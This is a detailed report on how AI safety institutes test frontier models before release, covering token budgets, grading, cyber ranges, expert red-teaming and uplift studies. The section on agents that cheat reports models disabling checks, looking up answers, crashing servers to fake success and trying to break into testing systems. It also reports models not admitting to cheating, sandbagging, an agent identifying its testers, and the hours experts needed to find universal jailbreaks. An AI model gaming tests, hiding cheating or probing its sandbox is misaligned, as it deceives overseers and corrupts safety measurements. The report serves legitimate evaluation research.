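The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a team with a very large set can tune on a smaller share. Splitting a small set makes the final score much less precise. If a team has 100 tasks and keeps 25 for scoring, the score of a model that solves about half of them has a standard error of ten percentage points. It would be hard to tell a model with a true success rate of 40 per cent from one with 60 per cent.

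The network wrote this guidance mainly for question sets, though it considers many of the practices useful for agent tests too. The largest agent tests are difficult to divide into practice and scoring portions. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an early 2026 study in which the institute tested seven models on two specially built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for multi-step attacks. Testers could keep one range for practice and the other for scoring, but they would then judge a model on only one range.

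### What a proxy model would have to show

Tuning and expert sessions need some version of the new model, so testers can do them early only on a proxy, meaning a similar earlier model. The AI Security Institute has considered using a proxy for most of its tests, but it would first have to show that the proxy closely resembles the final model.

The institute would have to compare the proxy with the final model in each area, not just on average, using the same tools and the same amount of elicitation. Anthropic's snapshots of Opus 4.5 had different strengths, so two versions could get the same average score even if one was better at weapons-related tasks and the other at hacking. The institute would also need to repeat the tests, because one model's score can change from run to run.

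Even then, a bad result on a proxy would be more informative than a good one. If an early version can help someone make a weapon, the developer has an immediate reason to worry about the final version, but a good result is less reassuring because the final version may have gained that ability since the test. A proxy is also a poor guide to safeguards if the developer is still adding them.

UK AISI's sabotage tests on early snapshots of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 give some support to the idea of testing an early version in place of the final model, since the findings seemed likely to hold for the released models. But both sets of tests covered only sabotage, and the institute received the Opus 4.5 snapshot only 11 days before release. They provide little evidence that a much earlier version could replace the final model in a test of biological or cyber skills.

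The institute could get better evidence by repeating some of its expert sessions after release, when there is no deadline, and comparing the results with those from the proxy. But the same experts would then have less time for the next model.

### The cost of confidentiality

An unreleased model is a trade secret, and a test for weapons knowledge can itself contain dangerous information. The AI Security Institute therefore divides its staff into groups with different levels of access. Each group has a list of named members, who see only what they need for their work. The institute also gives each main AI company and each pre-release test its own code name, which staff use in messages so that people outside the team don't learn which model is coming.

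Much of this effort is the same however short the test is. A three-day test needs its own code name and access list, just as a three-week test does. The rules can also slow the work down when something goes wrong, because the colleague who knows how to fix it may not be on the list.

The testers also have to protect their questions from the developer. Prompts to a closed model normally pass through the company's own systems, so the company could keep a copy. If those prompts later ended up in training data, the next model might score well because it had already been trained on the test. The institute wants guarantees that developers won't log its tests. It also has to tell a company enough about a weakness to fix it without disclosing the whole method, and in 2024 it was still working out with developers how much to reveal.

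An agent may also learn things that the testers meant to hide. In April 2026 UK AISI reported on an experiment in which it placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, identified one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. UK AISI changed its security arrangements further after an incident that August.

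### Faults that appear only when the model runs

A test suite that worked on public models can still fail on a new one. The new model may format its answers in a way the scorer doesn't recognise, or misunderstand an instruction that earlier models followed. It may also have trouble with the scaffold, as OpenAI's o1 did when it made errors in calling tools. A low score might then reflect a fault in the test setup more than the model's ability.

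The International Network recommends starting with small runs on a few tasks and moving to the full suite only when those runs work properly. It also suggests comparing early results with published scores or the developer's own, since a large gap may mean the provider is running the model with the wrong settings. An unreleased model usually has no published scores, so testers depend on the developer for this check.

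Some faults don't show up in the scores, so testers have to look for them in the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did. UK AISI's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals and faults in tool use. Many transcripts from the institute's automated tests run to dozens of printed pages. Even at five minutes each, reading 6,390 of them would take one person more than 500 hours, or about 13 working weeks.

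The institute can write software in advance to search the transcripts for likely problems, but people still have to check a sample to make sure it finds the right things. When they confirm a fault, they have to decide whether to repair the setup and rerun the affected tests. Doing so would take time from the work planned for the rest of the window.

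## What automated suites can establish in a short window

Once a test setup works, software can run hundreds of attempts at a set of tasks while staff do other work. The scores depend heavily on how each attempt runs, when it stops and how the software marks it.

### One attempt from start to finish

A hacking task from UK AISI's suite, for example, has a small simulated computer system with a weakness in it, a hidden flag, and rules about what the agent may attack. The software starts a fresh copy of the system in a sandbox and sends the model a prompt.

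From there the agent works in a loop, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes for the institute's larger tests. The model reasons about what to do and writes a command, such as one that lists the files on a machine. The scaffold runs the command and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. This continues until the agent submits the right flag or reaches a limit.

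The limit is usually a number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It covers both what the model reads and what it writes, and the model must reread the record of its earlier steps before each new one. If that record is 100,000 tokens long, 25 more steps will use 2.5 million tokens. When the record passes 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary written by the model. A poor summary could leave out a detail the model needs to solve the task.

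The software compares the submitted text with the flag and records a pass or a fail. It then repeats the task from a clean copy, because a model may solve a task once and fail it the next time. UK AISI has generally made five attempts per task with recent models.

The simplest way to combine results from repeated attempts is to average them. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Pass@N, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in N attempts, gives a higher figure. If a model solves each task in exactly one of five attempts, its average is 20 per cent but its Pass@5 is 100 per cent. Pass@N is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's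 reach only if the model solves it at least twice in five attempts, to exclude a single lucky run.

UK AISI also calculates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) explains that the institute timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The institute fits a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 80 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, that length was 16 minutes.

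### How one model marks another

An explanation of why a laboratory procedure failed can be partly right, which makes it harder to grade than the flag in a capture-the-flag task, which is either right or wrong. Multiple-choice questions would avoid this problem, but Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, preferred open questions because they give a much more complete picture of what a model can do.

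The expert who writes the marking guide, or rubric, for an open question has to specify what earns partial credit and which alternative answers are acceptable. Staff compare the marking model's scores with those of human experts on a sample of answers, and revise the model's instructions until the two agree well enough. UK AISI (2024) made this kind of comparison in its first published tests, where the marking model also assessed whether a tested model had complied with a harmful request.

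Even a small bias in marking can distort scores. If the marker accepts every right answer but also one in ten wrong ones, a model that is right 40 per cent of the time would score 46 per cent. The problem gets worse if testers allow several attempts and count the best. A model that answers a question wrongly five times would still have about a 41 per cent chance of passing it, assuming the marking mistakes are independent. McFadyen and colleagues found that extra attempts helped most on the two tests marked by a model. They checked whether unreliable marking was the reason and concluded that it was not.

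People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 48 per cent on the AI Security Institute's chemistry questions and 38 per cent on its biology questions, so a model can outperform these experts with a score that looks low.

Institutes can do most of the calibration before a new model arrives, but experts may have to mark a fresh sample by hand if the model writes in an unfamiliar style. UK AISI's *Science of Evaluations* page lists a statistical framework from July 2025 that assesses the automated marker's reliability while answering the main research question. This could make a separate calibration study unnecessary.

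### Money, tokens and hours

Once the tasks and marking are ready, testing another model takes little staff time and can be cheap. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports an average cost of about $10 per attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, and no attempt cost as much as $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks in McFadyen and colleagues' study would cost about $3,550. A newer model might cost several times as much per token, but the total would still be small compared with a budget of £66 million.

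More time is harder to get. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, agents doing computing tasks at a command line used roughly 7.3 million tokens in 3.3 hours. At that speed, an attempt would take about 23 hours to use 50 million tokens and 45 hours to use 100 million. These are rough estimates, since speed varies with the model and the task, but attempts this long would seriously constrain a team with three working days. The team can run many attempts in parallel, but it can't split one up, because each step depends on the one before. If somebody finds a fault in the setup on the second day, there may be no time for another full-length run.

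Longer attempts also bring diminishing returns. In UK AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the last. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the limit is so low that hardly any attempts succeed, falls as the limit rises, and rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that will fail anyway. The limit with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for an evaluator who wants value for money, though a hostile state might be willing to spend more.

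UK AISI has released optstop, a tool that stops testing a task once its estimate is precise or stable and continues testing tasks whose estimates are still uncertain.

### How a low limit hides capability

*More compute, more capability*, a briefing UK AISI published in July 2026, describes how scores change when testers raise the token limit. The institute's staff ran models with very large limits and recorded how the success rate changed as the models used more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues give the technical details. They tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five sets of tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, and added existing results from the institute's hacking tasks and one of its cyber ranges.

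On the hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the most capable models' 80 per cent time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Agents solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. The trend across the past year's models was also about 60 per cent steeper at the higher limit, so a government relying on the lower limit would have underestimated both the models' hacking ability and how fast it was growing.

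The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one because the longest task in the suite in May 2026 would have taken an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks were 8 hours or longer. Unless the institute added longer tasks before July, 14 hours is an extrapolation beyond its longest task. The direction of the change is much better established than its size.

A low token limit affects results most on longer tasks because they need more tokens. UK AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Newer models also make better use of a high limit than older ones, so a limit that was more than enough for last year's model may be too low for this year's.

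Outside hacking, the results were mixed. The table shows the average gain when McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit above the usual published limit, or above the top of the usual range.

| Test | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
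| TerminalBench | Command-line computing | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. The July briefing reports a much bigger improvement on software tasks, about 25 per cent, but for an increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The two findings are compatible because most of the improvement came before the table's starting point. HealthBench scores hardly improved. UK AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see whether it works.

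UK AISI now tests at several token limits and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the number of tokens beyond which a model stops solving harder tasks. It also hopes to use runs with small token budgets to predict the results of runs with large ones. That would be very useful in a three-day window if it worked, but the institute still listed it as an open question in July.

### What ten attempts on a cyber range can show

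UK AISI's best-known automated results of 2026 come from its two cyber ranges. The Last Ones is the 32-step, 20-hour attack on a company network. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The results below are from its April and May reports.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Average of 16 steps, never finished | Never finished |
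| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts, average of 22 steps | Never finished |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Finished in 6 of 10 attempts | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts | No completion reported |

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and UK AISI published its findings six days later. The institute called this pre-deployment testing but did not say when its access began, so we cannot infer from the six-day gap how long the tests took.

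Three successes in ten attempts prove that the model can complete this attack without human help, but they give only a rough idea of how often it would succeed. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 per cent for 3 out of 10, and about 26 to 88 per cent for 6 out of 10. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, chance alone could produce a gap at least this big in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the later version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

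Ten failures in ten attempts would be only limited evidence that a model can't complete a task, since a model that succeeds one time in ten will fail all ten attempts about 35 per cent of the time. Counting completed steps distinguishes a model that nearly finished from one that got nowhere. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which describes a separate set of open cyber ranges, also reports that results vary a lot from run to run.

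More attempts would narrow these intervals, but they would all be on the same simulated network, and a model might do well because that network happens to suit it. The only remedy is to build more ranges, and UK AISI had just two. Failures can also mislead. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary computer systems in Cooling Tower, so its failure revealed little about how well it could attack industrial equipment.

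The ranges are also easier than many real targets, because they had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the agent started with access to the network. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch brought no cyber catastrophe. That fits the institute's cautious conclusion fairly well, although a few weeks without disaster is weak evidence of safety.

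### Tasks that are too easy or already familiar

A test cannot distinguish between two models that both get nearly everything right. By May 2026, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest hacking tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and solved the sixth every time without the limit.

UK AISI kept the low limit and a simple scaffold partly for this reason. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. The low limit also keeps new scores comparable with old ones. But it makes the test harder by handicapping the model, which the July briefing warned about. The institute therefore needs a high-limit test to find out what a model can do and a low-limit test to follow the trend.

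The longer-term remedy is harder tasks, and UK AISI is building new ranges and adding active defences. Harder tasks take a lot of staff time to prepare. Timing one expert on a 20-hour range would take more than half a working week, and the institute would need several experts because some work faster than others. This work comes before the testing window, but the institute has to repeat it whenever the suite becomes too easy for new models.

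A model can also score well because it saw the questions in training or found the answers during the test. McFadyen and colleagues warn that newer models may have trained on some of the public FrontierMath problems. NIST reports that the testing company Scale AI caught models looking up answers online. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosted many of the test sets, performance fell by about 15 per cent.

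Private tasks are the best defence against models having seen test questions in training, but specialists have to write them. A public test can still give a useful warning if a model does far better on it than on private tasks of similar difficulty.

### Agents that cheat

Agents can also pass a test without doing what it is supposed to measure. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a late 2025 post on CAISI's research blog, Hamin and Edelman divide this into "solution contamination", where the agent gets information that gives away the answer, and "grader gaming", where it exploits a gap in the automated scoring. They used an AI tool to search the records of CAISI's past tests and found both.

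| Test | What the agents did | Attempts that succeeded by cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled the checks their code had to pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal test of known vulnerabilities) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the vulnerability | 4.8% |

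Most of these rates would barely change a score, but a rate of 4.8 per cent could reverse the order of two similar models and rank the one that did the task as intended lower. For CAISI, it doesn't matter whether the agent knew it was breaking a rule, because if the server crashed and the software recorded a successful hack, the measurement was wrong.

UK AISI counted attempts to cheat, including unsuccessful ones, and found many more. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026) reports that all five models in the analysis tried to cheat, and that GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1 per cent. In one case the institute had set up a task wrongly, which made it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's testing systems, and set off a security alert. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier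 model evaluations* states that the attempt did no damage but might have succeeded against less secure systems.

It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. NIST cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who gave models impossible versions of common tests and found that more capable models generally cheated more. UK AISI saw no clear trend and suspects that training methods matter more than ability. The findings may not conflict, since a model with no honest solution is in a different position from one that could solve the task.

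CAISI's remedies are to close loopholes in the tasks, state the rules clearly in the prompt, agree on what tools agents may use, and check the transcripts. Blocking internet access would also stop agents from looking up answers, but UK AISI allowed it in its July 2026 runs because a human attacker would have it.

Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't work well. The models in UK AISI's analysis did not reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. The institute therefore uses a second model to search the transcripts, and staff review transcripts by hand for every capability test it publishes. The institute knows of no published result inflated by cheating that it failed to detect.

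Checking flagged transcripts probably takes more staff time than any other part of an otherwise automated test. If a monitor flagged 14 per cent of 355 attempts, staff would have about 50 long transcripts to examine, which would take one person more than a week at an hour each. UK AISI acknowledges that the extra checking slows its results, and that pressure to work quickly may make it hard to check enough to be confident in them. Its newer tool, Transect, helps staff follow an agent's work and choose which parts to read closely.

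### Models that recognise a test or need more help

A model that recognises a test could do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, so its score may understate its ability. A pass obtained without cheating still proves an ability, but a fail could mean either that the model was unable to do the task or that it held back. Recognition is a greater problem for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model would sabotage research, because a model that behaves well under observation may not do so afterwards.

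UK AISI can make tests harder to recognise by removing identifying details from the sandbox, though the OpenClaw experiment showed that this takes repeated effort. Staff can also search transcripts for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In December 2025 the institute published a study of ten methods for detecting sandbagging. A developer could help by sharing results from earlier versions of the model, since an unexplained drop in one dangerous skill would deserve a closer look.

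Poor elicitation is a more ordinary reason for a low score. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold for every model and describe their results as a conservative lower bound. A scaffold built for a particular model might raise its score considerably, but building it could take days of the testing window.

Testers can also give a model more help than a real user could. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers to each question. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised the success rate by 9.3 points without feedback and by 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct. Somebody asking a chatbot a difficult scientific question has no answer key, so the second figure would exaggerate how much the chatbot could help them. Feedback is more realistic for hacking tasks, because an attacker can usually see whether the attack has worked.

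## What expert sessions add and what they cost

Automated tests usually run a model without human help. In ordinary use, a person can rephrase a question, spot a mistake or supply a missing fact, and so can someone with bad intentions. Expert sessions show how much difference this help makes. The AI Security Institute values these sessions for their depth of insight, but they take much more human effort than automated tests and cover fewer areas. In their joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, for instance, the British and American institutes probed only three tasks by hand.

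### Fixed scenarios and open goals

In a session with a fixed scenario, the expert asks the model for help with each step of a crime, such as choosing a fraud's victims, writing to them and moving the money. The expert keeps the transcript and judges whether each answer is correct, whether it leaves out something essential, and whether it adds anything a criminal could not easily find elsewhere. These judgments show which steps the model would make easier. An average score can hide this, because a model might be good at nine steps but useless for a tenth that the whole plan depends on.

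OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test that appears to be of this kind. CAISI, working with other parts of the US government, tested whether the model could give biology experts technical help in hypothetical national-security scenarios. CAISI saw no broad increase in ability over the Helpful Only version of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. Specialists from government agencies had also reviewed o1 in 2024.

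When a session has an open goal, the expert chooses each question based on the model's last answer. The result is a record of what the expert tried and how far they got. Such a session can reveal a use of the model that nobody thought to include in a question set, but two experts may try quite different approaches, which makes it hard to compare models.

Experts' judgments of progress may also differ from test scores. GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on hacking challenges and on a test of finding vulnerabilities, but CAISI's cyber specialists saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex when they tested it by hand. They also examined how well it chose targets, which a capture-the-flag task cannot measure because the testers have already chosen the target. When the launch version refused a request, the specialists switched to a version with reduced refusals.

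An expert can be a poor stand-in for a beginner because experts know the right terms and notice wrong answers that a beginner might follow. If the risk comes from inexperienced attackers, the AI Security Institute recommends prompts that reflect their limited knowledge, perhaps taken directly from recordings of inexperienced people using AI systems.

### Hints and corrections

Suppose an agent completes 12 steps of a simulated attack and then overlooks a password. The automated test records 12 steps but doesn't show whether the agent could have done the rest. An expert can tell the agent where to look and let it continue. If it then finishes the attack, a single gap was holding it back, and the next model may well close that gap. If it soon gets stuck again, its weakness is more general. The expert has to record every hint and how far the agent got after it, because a success with three hints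 is not comparable to a success without any.

Testers can build some hints into automated tests. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes two versions of a test on designing plasmids (circular pieces of DNA). In the easier version, the model gets the database references for the sequences it needs, while in the harder one it has to work out what it needs and find it. The best models had reached 100 per cent on the easier version and were improving on the harder one, though they still struggled to complete a whole design. The institute has also scored the stages of a cyber range separately, so that failure at one stage does not hide ability at the next. These tests are easy to repeat, but somebody has to guess in advance where models will get stuck.

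Correcting an agent takes more of the expert's attention, because the expert has to follow the work as it happens. The expert might stop a command that won't work or tell the agent to abandon a dead end. It helps to record the number and kind of corrections, and how long the expert would have needed to do the job alone. Testers can then judge whether a model that can't finish a task by itself would still save a skilled person a lot of time.

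In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.5 could keep up research into software vulnerabilities for several days, in projects that OpenAI supervised and redirected. It never produced a complete working attack by itself, and OpenAI found that its main weakness was judging which leads deserved more effort. A skilled hacker could supply that judgement, so tests of the model working alone may understate the risk.

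### What one failed session proves

UK AISI normally repeated each automated task ten times for the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but it usually tries an expert scenario only once. If the model fails that one trial, its true success rate could still be as high as 95 per cent, using a standard 95 per cent confidence bound. If it fails all ten of its trials, the bound is about 26 per cent.

How much testers should learn from a single failure depends on how often a capable model would succeed. Suppose they think a model is equally likely to be able or unable to help with a scenario. If a capable model would succeed in nine sessions out of ten, one failure reduces the chance that this model is capable from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. If a capable model would succeed in only three sessions out of ten, the chance falls only to about 41 per cent. One failed session can therefore be fairly good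 evidence against a reliable ability, but it is poor evidence against an occasional one.

This treats the whole session as one trial, which is a little unfair because an expert may make dozens of attempts in an afternoon and learn from each. But those attempts all draw on the same person's ideas, so a second expert with different training would probably add more than another afternoon with the first.

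Expert sessions cost little in salary. At £145,000 a year, the top of UK AISI's usual range for technical staff, six hours of one person's time costs a little over £500. A full automated run of the institute's hacking tasks with a high token limit would cost about five times as much. But buying more tokens is much easier than finding another person who understands both AI models and biological weapons, and six hours is about a quarter of one expert's time in a window of three working days.

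### Expert hours as a measure of safeguards

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to give answers its developer's rules forbid, and a universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests. By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. A pass-or-fail record would have given every system the same result, so the institute also measures how long its experts need to find one.

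Its best-known comparison is between two unnamed models released six months apart in 2024–25. The requests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the second's, a difference of about 40 times. The institute made similar comparisons within one model and between types of model:

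| Comparison | Less expert time | More expert time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 times |
| Other misuse against biological misuse, same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 times |
| Open-weight model against a well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 times |

The 40-fold figure compares two models on one category of request, and two recent models from different companies also differed by at least a factor of ten on that category. The figure therefore doesn't mean that AI safeguards in general became 40 times stronger in six months.

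The 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public and succeeded 98 per cent of the time. The seven-hour attack required the expert to develop something new and succeeded 89 per cent of the time. The second attack may therefore have taken longer partly just because the second model no longer had a well-known weakness. The seven hours also measure how long the new attack took to discover. If someone published it, the next person might need only minutes, at least until the developer fixed the weakness.

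The time experts take to develop an attack also doesn't directly measure danger. The institute measured whether the model complied, and a compliant answer may be wrong or too technical for a beginner to use. The institute expects a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the second one.

Government testers can have other advantages over real attackers. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, it had details of their design and could read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations. OpenAI had also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). Late in the testing, developing a universal attack set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they finished. But many real attackers can work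 on a released model at once, for months, and only one has to succeed.

In April 2026 UK AISI tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including requests to an agent working over several turns. This is probably the six-hour result that The New York Times reported the following month. Six hours is close to the seven hours for biological misuse in the earlier comparison, and much longer than the 10 minutes for other misuse in the table. The models, the requests and possibly the testers' access were different, so these figures can't establish a trend, but they may mean that developers have begun to defend against hacking as seriously as against biological weapons.

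An institute can't avoid these sessions by estimating the strength of a model's safeguards from its general ability. When UK AISI compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, the scores accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. The effort a developer put into its defences seemed to matter much more.

### How software extends an expert's work

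Experts leave most of the typing to software, as in the anthrax session The New York Times watched. The software can vary and repeat attempts much faster than a person can. The experts decide what would count as a dangerous answer, drop approaches that aren't working and check whether an apparent success is real.

Software can also improve on an expert's first idea. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers built a system that refined a weak attack, step by step, into an effective universal jailbreak. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, to help find security flaws in that same product.

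Developers can automate on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that an automated search for universal jailbreaks used over 700,000 hours of processor time, measured in A100 chips, or about 80 years on one chip. OpenAI also used human experts and outside testers, and planned to keep the automated search running after release.

As the software improves, expert hours become harder to interpret, because six hours with a powerful search program may involve more attempts than six weeks by hand. A fair comparison between two models would need the same tools and access for both, and testers would have to report the number of attempts and the amount of computing used as well as the hours.

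### What the experts found and what developers fixed

Developers have published several accounts of weaknesses found this way. The table draws on the two 2025 articles by OpenAI and Anthropic and on the GPT-5.5 system card.

| System | Testers | Finding | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI | Two new security vulnerabilities | Fixed within one business day |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | UK AISI | More than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports | Changes to the product, to policy enforcement and to the training of its classifiers |
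| Safeguards for models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | CAISI and UK AISI | A range of weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks | Some patches, and a redesign of the safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 cyber safeguards, 2026 | UK AISI | One universal jailbreak | Several updates, but UK AISI could not verify the final version |

An automated test would probably have missed the attack that CAISI's team found against ChatGPT Agent. The team had found two flaws but first thought they were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. After further analysis, it combined the flaws with an attack on the AI model itself, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to take control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. Finding this attack required people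 who understood both ordinary computer security and AI agents.

This work also took time. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it learn how the system worked, but it did this testing on the released product. UK AISI's work on the biological safeguards began in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its staff met with OpenAI's about once a week, and each round of fixes led to another round of testing. OpenAI concluded that ongoing work like this can go deeper than a single test before release.

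Anthropic came to a similar view. It gave the institutes several early versions of its classifiers, the programs that screen for harmful exchanges, and showed them the classifiers' scores during testing. The institutes could start with an unprotected model and then attack stronger defences one at a time. One of their jailbreaks led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards to address a whole class of weakness instead of just blocking that attack. Such a redesign is more valuable than a patch, but it would be hard to complete in the few days between a short testing window and a launch.

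A fix also needs another test. After UK AISI reported a jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI made several changes, but the version it sent back had a configuration problem, so the institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI reports that these safeguards blocked every serious cyber jailbreak verified in its other outside testing. That is encouraging, but those attacks were different from UK AISI's, and the public has only OpenAI's account of the result.

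The institutes have published much less about these fixes. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards, but leaves the companies to report the findings. The 2025 articles show that CAISI's experts can find serious flaws. Transformer noticed that these experts were absent from the mid-2026 system cards, and the articles make a lack of skill a less likely explanation.

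### Why uplift studies seldom fit the window

Expert sessions don't show whether ordinary people would achieve more with the model than without it. Uplift studies test this, but UK AISI reserves them for its most thorough stage of testing, which can take several weeks.

In one AI Security Institute study, people without scientific expertise tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probability, so if 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, the success rate among model users would have been about 54 per cent, with an interval of about 41 to 66 per cent. The institute's report does not give the actual success rates, so the size of the practical difference is unclear. Someone would also still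 have to carry out the protocol to recover the virus.

These studies also need many participants. A study would need about 30 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 54 per cent, and nearly 300 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 per cent. A new model may be only slightly more helpful than the one before it, so a study comparing the two could need far more people than one comparing a model with an internet search. No institute could recruit and test hundreds of volunteers in a week, and few developers would want that many people to use an unreleased model.

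It makes more sense to run these studies between releases, on models that are already available. A finding that a model gives beginners substantial help probably also applies to a more capable successor with similar safeguards, but a finding of little or no uplift may be out of date by the time the researchers have analysed the results.

Laboratory studies take longer still, because participants carry out experiments as well as plan them. UK AISI reports from its internal studies that novices can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. The second finding doesn't establish that more interaction caused the success, because the people who interacted most may also have been the most determined. Researchers would have to assign different amounts of help at random to separate the effect of help from that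 of determination.

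## Deciding which models get expert time

Expert sessions and uplift studies take so much skilled labour that an institute has to choose which models get them. The AI Security Institute's rule is to use slow tests only after a worrying or surprising result. This rule comes from a scheme it published in October 2024, which sorts tests into three tiers.

| Level | What testers do | Time needed | When a model reaches it |
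|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (light) | Run automated tests in many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checking and reporting | Testing starts here |
| 2 (standard) | Tune prompts and tools by hand, devise new attacks, study individual successes and failures, hold some expert sessions | 1–2 weeks | Level 1 suggests a relevant gain over the best earlier model in an area of concern |
| 3 (elevated) | Hold full expert sessions, sometimes with an uplift study | Several weeks | The model shows a significant jump in capability, or level 2 produces concerning findings |

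Level 1 is for spotting possible problems quickly. The institute rated level 1's accuracy as low and had little confidence that it would bring out a model's best performance. The institute expected to need level 2 before it could draw meaningful conclusions.

Whether a new model goes to level 2 depends on how it compares with earlier models. If experts have already examined the best earlier model and found its risks tolerable, a new model that scores no higher probably won't add much danger. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an association of AI developers, explains this reasoning in more detail. A developer can argue that a new model is broadly weaker than one it has already judged safe without safeguards, or that it is about as capable as one that safeguards made safe and will have similar safeguards.

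UK AISI's trigger for level 2 mentions only capability. A new model with the same abilities as the last one but weaker safeguards would not clearly meet it, although releasing that model would be more dangerous.

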